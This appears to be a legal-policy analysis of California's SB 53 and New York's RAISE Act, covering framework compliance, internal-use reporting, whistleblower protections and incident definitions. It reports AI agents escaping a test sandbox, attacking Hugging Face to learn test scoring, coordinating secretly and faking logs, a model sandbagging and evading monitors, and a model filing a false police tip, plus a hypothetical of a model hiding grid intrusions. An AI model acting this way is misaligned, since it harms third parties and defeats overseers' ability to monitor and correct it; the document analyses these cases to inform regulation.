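OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The company had committed to applying special safeguards to such models in case they deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The Midas Project's complaint alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The complaint concerned the Preparedness Framework because the Frontier Governance Framework did not yet exist.

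OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think the model had this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and found no ambiguity.

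The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already scored highest on measures of how well models complete tasks on their own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures and the judgement of its internal experts.

OpenAI treated uncertainty inconsistently. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* explains that the company was treating the model as high-risk in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. On autonomy, where OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence, it assumed the model was below that level. Either assumption might be defensible, but the second meant that OpenAI did not have to apply the safeguards in dispute.

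OpenAI wrote the rule and publicly explained its reading of it, which may have been sincere, only when it released the model to which the rule might apply. If developers can do this whenever their wording is unclear, the duty to comply with their frameworks constrains them much less. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Interpreting safety frameworks in a similar way would encourage developers to write clearly, though it might also encourage them to promise less.

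The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment when using models internally on a large scale.

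### GPT-6 Astra

By September 2026 OpenAI had a Frontier Governance Framework, on which the Midas Project based its next complaint. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets out three tiers of increasing danger for every category except harmful manipulation. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had not assigned a tier in any category when it released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

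OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control.

The omission matters less in some categories than in others. For cyberattacks, the missing tier would add little. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and the top tier in the Frontier Governance Framework describes almost the same ability. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI had defined no tiers to assign and had called its approach "exploratory". SB 53 does not count manipulation among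 the catastrophic risks.

The main problem is loss of control, on which OpenAI published much relevant evidence in Astra's system card. OpenAI found the model better aligned than its predecessor, but also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the ability to reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods is one indicator that a model belongs in the second tier. The findings are therefore directly relevant to Astra's classification, and OpenAI's conclusion should have interested the public.

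Whether the omission was illegal depends partly on how firmly OpenAI had committed itself. It wrote that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that the loss-of-control tiers, except those on AI self-improvement, might change substantially. But it also wrote, without such qualifications, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

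If OpenAI assessed Astra against the loss-of-control tiers, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result at launch. If it did not, it has to explain why the assessment was inappropriate or impracticable for its most capable model, in the same summer that its agents attacked another company. Its best defence is probably that the statute requires a summary of results but not tier labels, so the alignment findings in the system card were enough. That argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had connected the findings to the framework. On loss of control, the complaint seems more persuasive than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on how to read a disputed sentence.

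Neither allegation is known to have led to an official finding. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes and does not mention SB 53.

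## Telling the state about internal use of models, and protecting employees who report

A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and owes the public no transparency report during that time. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expected that the models companies run internally would usually be more capable than the ones on sale. Companies may also run them with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the limits of what a model can do. The California Attorney General has alleged in court that OpenAI leaves out or removes protections while it trains and experiments with models, and that the models it is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attack on Hugging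 Face in July 2026 involved an unreleased model.

SB 53 gives the state two ways to learn about such dangers before a release: summaries from the company and reports from its employees.

### The duty to send summaries

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. Cal OES quotes the full rule on the page for its reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The developer files every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing. The act does not define "reasonable" or require Cal OES to approve the schedule, so a developer could propose a yearly summary. At the pace of OpenAI's releases in 2026, the company could replace a model before the state received a yearly summary about it.

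The word "any" limits this duty to assessments the company has made. Suppose a company starts using a new model for its own research in January, and in February its safety staff test whether the model can disable the company's monitoring. The company must cover that assessment in its next summary. If the staff don't assess that risk, by this test or another way, the company doesn't have to tell the state anything about it. If no summary arrives, Cal OES cannot tell whether the company made no assessment or failed to file its summary.

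The act also sets no minimum contents for the summary and gives Cal OES no express power to demand the full assessment. A developer could reduce a long assessment that found several ways around its monitoring to a paragraph about risks it considers manageable. The ban on materially misleading statements limits this, but an official who sees only the summary would struggle to notice a violation.

Arnold and Llerena argued that a company has an incentive to skip assessments, or do them less rigorously, if it must report only the assessments it does and the law sets no minimum standard for them. The incentive is probably weak when the company expects good results, since a confidential summary takes little work to write. It is stronger when staff suspect the results will be bad, because a written finding could later appear in a lawsuit.

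The safety framework partly offsets this, since it must cover internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" (quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The developer must follow its framework, so if it promises to test every model before wide internal use, it is legally required to run those tests and include each one in a summary. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind had extended its framework to internal deployment. But a developer that promises to assess internal use only "where appropriate" keeps most of its freedom to skip the assessment.

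The act also does not define internal use. Engineers who write software with an unreleased model are plainly using it, but a company that is still training or testing a model could argue that it is not yet using it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). No other major AI company had yet asked for changes to the law. Encode's Nathan Calvin, who had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework earlier that year, welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers.

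The state's own proposals go further. The Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommended compulsory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It also called for transparency about AI research that AI systems carry out. Compulsory testing would largely remove the incentive to avoid assessments, but for now these are only recommendations.

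### Who can see the summaries

California guards internal-use summaries more closely than the other reports it collects under SB 53. Cal OES must restrict them to "personnel with a specific need to know the information", according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. A separate provision lets Cal OES or the attorney general share reports of critical safety incidents and reports from covered employees with other parts of government, but it does not mention internal-use summaries.

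| | Incident reports | Covered employees' reports | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| The public can request them under the state's public-records law | No | No | No |
| The state publishes anonymised information about them each year | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, from 2027 | No |

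The act does not expressly forbid officials to share the summaries. But when a statute lists what officials may pass on, courts often infer that the legislature deliberately left out everything else. "Personnel" could be read to include people outside Cal OES who need to know, such as an investigator in the attorney general's office, but a cautious official would probably keep the summary inside Cal OES. If the events in a summary are also a critical safety incident, the developer must file an incident report, which officials can share. The report must state whether internal use was involved.

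Arnold and Llerena found it confusing that some states, such as Illinois, restrict the sharing of this information. They thought assessments of internal use and unreleased models were perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, an area where states often lack the expertise and authority to act. A summary could be useful to the federal government because it concerns a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

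SB 53's rule for sharing incident reports would also have worked for summaries. Officials need only "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they share an incident report. The case for keeping summaries secret is that they might reveal a weakness in a company's most powerful model, and the trade associations that opposed SB 53 feared that hackers or foreign adversaries would steal such information from Cal OES. But incident reports can contain equally sensitive details. Because summaries are harder to share, California can warn the federal government more easily after a dangerous model has caused an incident than before.

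In New York, DIGIT may be able to use its rule-making power to specify what a summary must contain. SB 53 gives Cal OES much narrower rule-making power over reporting, which lets it designate a federal incident-reporting standard that developers may follow instead of the state's. Arnold and Llerena thought rule-making authority was probably necessary for reporting on unreleased models, because officials cannot know in advance which details will matter.

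### What employees can report

Employees may know about assessments that their company skipped or results that it left out of a summary. SB 53 gives the most protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not use a contract or company policy to prevent such an employee from making a protected report, or retaliate against the employee for making one.

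Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) gives the text of the main provision protecting employees who report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its work creates a catastrophic risk that is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline also takes these reports.

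The employee provisions cover more models than the rest of the act. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), they define catastrophic risk in terms of a frontier developer's foundation models, not only its frontier models. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from a small distilled model even if the company owes no transparency report for it.

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* offered two readings. The broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. The narrow one covers only the safety team, or even just the members who deal with catastrophic risk. The institute thought that most employees whose work relates to AI safety were likely to be covered, but that a court might have to decide.

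Other employees still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 explicitly preserves. That law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. Suppose a programmer on a product team notices an unreleased model switching off its own activity logs. If the company committed in its framework to monitor internal models continuously, it may be violating the framework and therefore SB 53, and the programmer can safely report it. If the company committed to little, there may be no violation to report. The programmer would then be protected only if they counted as a covered employee under SB 53 and had reason to fear a catastrophe. A vague framework therefore reduces both what the company has to do and what most of its staff can safely report.

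### The internal channel and the remedies

Large frontier developers must provide a way for covered employees to warn the company anonymously. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. This should make it difficult for a middle manager to keep a warning from senior leaders.

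Employees who use the channel may not stay anonymous. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a company could often work out who had written a report, particularly if only a small group can use the channel, and that the act does not expressly stop it from trying. An employee may use the channel with a good-faith belief that there is a danger, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

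An employee who does have a claim has fairly strong remedies. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision to dismiss or punish them. The company must then prove, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done so anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and in deciding whether to do so it must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

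The state's own penalty for retaliation is a much weaker deterrent than a lawsuit by the employee. The Institute for Law & AI put the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. But to bring a lawsuit, somebody who has just lost a job would have to sue one of the richest companies in the world.

### Who lost protection in September 2025

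Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final vote, amendments limited the bill's own protections to employees in safety roles, according to an investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Wiener later said he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who was involved in the changes.

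Leaving out contractors is the most damaging change. AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses or to run safety evaluations, so they may be the first to see a dangerous result. The Public Press reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. Newsom's own expert group had recommended protecting them, and federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways already do. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would also cover contractors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

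Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise to the Public Press. Gandhi said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which wanted to keep their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public". But SB 53 protects reports to managers and certain government authorities, not leaks to newspapers. The state's public-records law does not apply to covered employees' reports, so extending the same protection to contractors would not have made anything public.

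The trade associations objected to any special rules for AI. In their letter, quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they argued that existing law already protected people who reported illegal conduct and gave everyone a clear line to follow. They added that researchers often disagree about what is risky, so "specific and substantial danger" would mean different things to different people. The phrase does leave room for argument. But with few rules on what a developer may build or how it must test its models, a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law, and the state's general law would not have protected an employee who reported it.

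Critics also object to the threshold for catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called it arbitrary and difficult to prove. Read literally, the act would not protect a covered employee who warned of a danger to 49 people, unless the company was also breaking the law. The Institute for Law & AI noted that a large cyberattack would not count either if a person had directed the model to carry it out.

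SB 53 can protect employees who speak up before harm occurs, because the statute refers to a danger resulting from a foreseeable risk. The Public Press went too far in concluding that it does not. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof that a catastrophe would happen. The Institute for Law & AI considered this standard favourable to whistleblowers, though a cautious employee may well stay silent without a lawyer's opinion that the evidence is good enough.

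### New York's counterpart

The final RAISE Act has no employee provisions, so New York relies on its general whistleblower law. Unlike California's law, it covers contractors and protects people who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if the danger is not catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI noted that significant harm to a single person can be enough.

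A contract evaluator in Manhattan may therefore be better protected than one doing the same job in San Francisco. But New York does not require AI companies to offer an anonymous reporting channel like SB 53's, with its monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. New York's broader protection will also mainly help people who work in the state, while many leading developers have their headquarters in California.

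### What companies and employees have filed

A developer that followed the default schedule would have reached its third quarterly deadline around the end of September 2026. Cal OES's page shows that the portal accepts internal-use summaries but does not list how many it has received. The annual report Cal OES must produce from 2027 covers only critical safety incidents, so it need not include that number either. Without a voluntary disclosure or a leak, the public may never learn whether a particular company has submitted a summary.

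ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explained that, from 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report of anonymised information about what covered employees have reported. No report under SB 53 is publicly known so far.

The first count could be low even if employees have seen things that worry them. Before SB 53 passed, the AI Whistleblower Initiative published preliminary results from a study of people working at AI companies. Very few of them trusted the government to handle a report quickly and knowledgeably, and one said they would not try to contact a regulator without knowing the right person or agency. SB 53 now requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, but contractors get no such notice.

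## Deciding whether an incident must be reported

Incident reports cover events that have already happened, while internal-use summaries and employees' reports can warn a state about a danger before anything has gone wrong. Every frontier developer must file incident reports, whatever its revenue. The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, often when nobody outside the company knows about it.

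### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Arnold and Llerena pointed out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm.

| Kind of incident | Must harm have occurred? | A serious event that would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them without authority | Yes: death or bodily injury | A foreign intelligence service steals an unreleased model, but nobody is hurt |
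| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A model's cyberattack closes a port and costs $900 million |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes: death or bodily injury | A model openly ignores its instructions and runs for weeks on other companies' computers |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and must not occur in a test designed to elicit it | A model hides a trivial shortcut in its programming work |

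The amount of harm that makes an incident reportable varies widely. If someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model, one minor injury is enough, because the acts set no minimum severity for bodily injury. If the model causes only financial damage, the loss must exceed $1 billion. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, so the value of destroyed data could count towards that sum. A fall in share prices could not be counted, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

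Only the deception category can give a state early warning, but it is easy to overlook. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing that August, described SB 53 as covering incidents that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention deception.

### Deadlines and contents

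In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The act does not define discovery, so a company could argue that it discovers an incident only once it has concluded that the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. In a case of deception, the company would first have to work out whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, which could take weeks.

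New York's act largely closes this gap. The New York State Senate's text gives a developer 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The sensible reading is that the 72 hours run from whichever comes first. If a developer could choose the later starting point, the second one would almost never matter, because a company will normally have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination.

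Both states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours of discovering the risk.

The reporting forms in both states must ask for only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
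- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. Either state can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own.

#### An example from March 2027

Suppose a developer covered by both acts uses an unreleased frontier model to write software. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the model's activity logs. At noon on Wednesday 3 March, investigators establish that the model falsified the logs to hide repeated attempts to break into an electricity company's control systems. Nobody had asked it to do this, in a test or otherwise. At noon on 10 March, the developer's safety committee formally decides that this was a critical safety incident.

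The investigators' findings on 3 March are enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so New York's deadline is noon on Saturday 6 March. Waiting for the committee's decision doesn't extend it. California's deadline is 18 March if the developer discovered the incident on 3 March. If the developer can persuade the state that it discovered the incident only when the committee made its decision, the deadline is 25 March, 19 days after New York's.

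The report could be brief. It might give the date of the falsified logs, explain that the model deceived its developer in a way that suggested a greater risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, describe the events in two sentences, and confirm that they involved internal use. The developer would not have to explain how it caught the model or say whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

Now suppose that at 8 a.m. on 4 March, the investigators find that the model got into the control systems and is about to cut off a hospital's power. The developer must alert an appropriate authority by 8 a.m. on 5 March, because the deception already made the event a critical safety incident. If the model had done the same thing openly and nobody had yet been hurt, the event would not meet the definition, and on a literal reading neither act would require the 24-hour warning. A responsible company would call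 the police anyway, but this is a strange gap in an emergency rule.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The definition's first major test came in July 2026. OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could hack. To measure their true ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the models escaped the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

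According to the California Assembly's background paper, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, and the intrusion extended to accounts on several other online services. The nonprofit evaluator METR later found that the agents had communicated through a hidden message board. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored its test. Early accounts had said that they wanted the answers.

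Nobody was physically hurt, and the financial harm was limited. That rules out the three categories that require harm, even though the agents had plainly escaped OpenAI's control. SB 53 therefore required a report only if the event counted as deception.

### Applying the deception category

Arnold and Llerena considered this question in July, soon after the attack became public. They divided the category into three elements, all of which an event must meet, and found some uncertainty about each.

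**Deceiving the developer.** This criterion requires that the model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But they might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

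METR's investigation has since made this element much easier to establish. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use such logs to monitor agents, so faking them is close to a textbook example of using deception to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were pursuing a better score rather than trying to evade oversight. The acts do not define "deceptive techniques" or specify whether a model must intend to deceive.

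**Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception itself, so KQED went too far in reporting that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking in a controlled environment, and Arnold and Llerena knew of nothing to suggest that it was designed to allow an attack on a real company. OpenAI could argue that the models did what it asked by defeating security measures, but it had not asked them to deceive OpenAI, so this element seems to be met.

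Arnold and Llerena thought **materially increased catastrophic risk** was the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking ability makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. An intrusion that does little financial damage is also far less severe than 50 deaths or a billion-dollar loss.

There is also a reasonable case that the attack should be reported. The acts define catastrophic risk to include the risk of enormous harm from a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both at once, and hundreds of them cooperated. The attack was therefore evidence of what the models would do without being told to, as well as of what they could do. Someone who had thought such behaviour unlikely would have good reason to raise their estimate of the risk. But the acts don't specify what the risk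 must have increased from, or how large an increase is material, so a company that doesn't want to report an incident can usually find a justification.

### Cal OES's answer, and how the public found out

Two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Lawmakers pressed OpenAI and Anthropic representatives about the recent incidents, according to the Daily Journal's *California lawmakers press OpenAI, Anthropic on AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told the lawmakers that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

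The spokesperson's general point was right, but it does not explain which element was missing, and this was no ordinary cybersecurity incident. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow testified. Now that the faked logs are known, Cal OES's conclusion depends almost entirely on the view that the attack did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. That view is defensible but not obviously correct.

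The public learned of the attack from the companies involved. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI revealed its role on 21 July. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, though that is not the same as filing a report under SB 53.

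OpenAI's disclosure prompted others. Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity evaluations and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, after a mistake in setting up a test environment gave them internet access. Meta also disclosed incidents. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, a case the company had not made public itself. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either.

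Even if the attack on Hugging Face had been reportable, Cal OES might not have learned of it any sooner. OpenAI had identified its own models by 21 July at the latest, so the 15-day deadline would have fallen no later than 5 August. The public would not have seen the report, because the state's public-records law exempts it. A duty to report would mainly have guaranteed that the state learned of the attack whether or not OpenAI wanted to discuss it.

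Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate the incident but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the failures. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question. Members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI with little success.

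### The false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

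In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report of this event. Nobody was hurt, and a false tip that ended up in a spam folder is weak evidence that a catastrophe is coming. The deception category covers only models that deceive their own developers, and this model misled the police. Working around one of Anthropic's restrictions might count as subverting its controls, but not necessarily by deception. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. If it is not a frontier model, California would have encouraged,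 but not required, Anthropic to report even a true critical safety incident.

It makes sense not to treat a false tip as a near-catastrophe, but the delay points to a more general weakness in both acts. Their deadlines run from what the developer discovers or learns, and neither act sets a deadline for noticing an incident. Anthropic found its three earlier intrusions only when OpenAI's announcement led it to look. A developer that monitors its models badly will therefore have less to report. Its safety framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, but neither act sets a minimum standard for identifying them.

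No developer is publicly known to have reported a critical safety incident under SB 53, but the reports are confidential, so one could have done so without the public finding out. New York's reporting requirement has not yet taken effect. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

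### Is the definition too narrow?

According to the California Assembly (2025), late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the definition by limiting certain categories to incidents that result in harm. Lawmakers made these changes to meet objections from the bill's opponents.

There are better reasons for a narrow definition than placating opponents. The Reason Foundation, writing before the attack on Hugging Face, praised SB 53 for basing rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. It also worried that the quarterly internal-use summaries could turn into "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real dangers. The same could happen to incident reports. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt, Cal OES would struggle to find the few that mattered.

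Arnold and Llerena argued that the definition is far too narrow. If a model kills dozens of people, the government will hear about it without a report, and reports are more useful when they tell officials something they don't already know. Under the definition, the developer must also decide whether an event amounts to deception and increases catastrophic risk before it has to tell anyone, but answering those questions often takes more information, which a reporting system is meant to produce.

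SB 53's findings support requiring reports before anyone is injured. The Legislature wanted timely reports so that public authorities would be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks" and the government could respond if models developed capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". If developers had to report only after someone was injured, their reports would come too late to warn the state of an emerging risk.

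KQED noted that California law already requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. The victim of an attack by an AI agent may therefore have to tell the public, while the company whose agent carried out the attack does not have to report it to anyone.

The objection about paperwork is weak because a report needs only four pieces of information. If OpenAI had reported each of the 80 or more times it lost control of agents during testing, a state emergency office could have handled the reports, and a pattern among them might have been more informative than any single one. The concern about trivial reports is a good reason to choose the wider definition carefully, but it doesn't justify keeping the present one.

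A wider definition alone would not be enough. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders needed OpenAI to answer, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received, how long the company took to detect the breach and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it. A developer can complete the four items in a state report without answering any of these. Arnold and Llerena therefore wanted states to have rule-making authority over what reports contain, and investigative powers to obtain information the reports leave out.

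### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack through "multiple state pathways". A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

The California Legislature's text of SB 1047 required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident". The term included a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, even without deception or injury. OpenAI's agents arguably acted in this way, and arguably showed that the company's controls had critically failed. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and much the same question makes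 it uncertain whether SB 53 applies. OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident under SB 1047, but it would have had grounds to dispute this.

Wiener's claim is more persuasive for the rest of the bill. Its cybersecurity and shutdown requirements applied before training began, so they would have covered unreleased models. Calvin argued that its compulsory audits could also have led to extra measures against loss of control. It is impossible to know whether any of this would have stopped the attack, and an auditor might have missed the flaw that the agents found.

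New York also dropped a wider definition of a reportable incident when it rewrote the RAISE Act in March 2026, less than four months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the National Law Review, an incident could qualify under the original wording if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even without deception.

European rules have a similar weakness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examined whether the European Union's definition of a serious incident would have covered the attack. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "serious harm to property" appears to mean damage to physical objects, at least for AI systems. The European Commission has recognised that the definition fits AI models poorly and has tried to address cybersecurity incidents in its guidelines.

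### Proposals for a wider definition

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for governments to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for serious incidents in which a model's conduct "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

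OpenAI's wording would suit a reporting rule well because engineers can usually establish, without estimating the risk of a catastrophe, whether a model could have got into someone else's system. The word "could" would also cover near misses. But OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor, which by itself would inform only the developer. For the state to be informed too, California would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI's wording would also not cover an incident in which a model took over much of its own developer's network without reaching anyone else's.

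In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. OpenAI has said that stronger security during training and evaluation brought "great cost and delays". California could avoid most of the disadvantage to smaller competitors by imposing the monitoring duty only on large frontier developers. Reporting an intrusion a company already knows about costs very little, so that duty could apply to all developers.

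Arnold and Llerena proposed a broader approach, in which developers would at a minimum report stolen models and loss of control, even when no harm results. They would choose other incidents by how much a report was likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Developers could submit most of these reports periodically. If an urgent report would distract staff from containing an incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details later.

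The table applies these definitions to three events. OpenAI's wording appears as it would work if California used it for reporting.

| Definition | Attack on Hugging Face | Theft of weights, no injury | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Disputed; Cal OES said no | No | No |
| SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act | Probably | Yes, if it increased the risk of critical harm | No |
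| OpenAI's wording | Yes | No, if the thief was a person | No |
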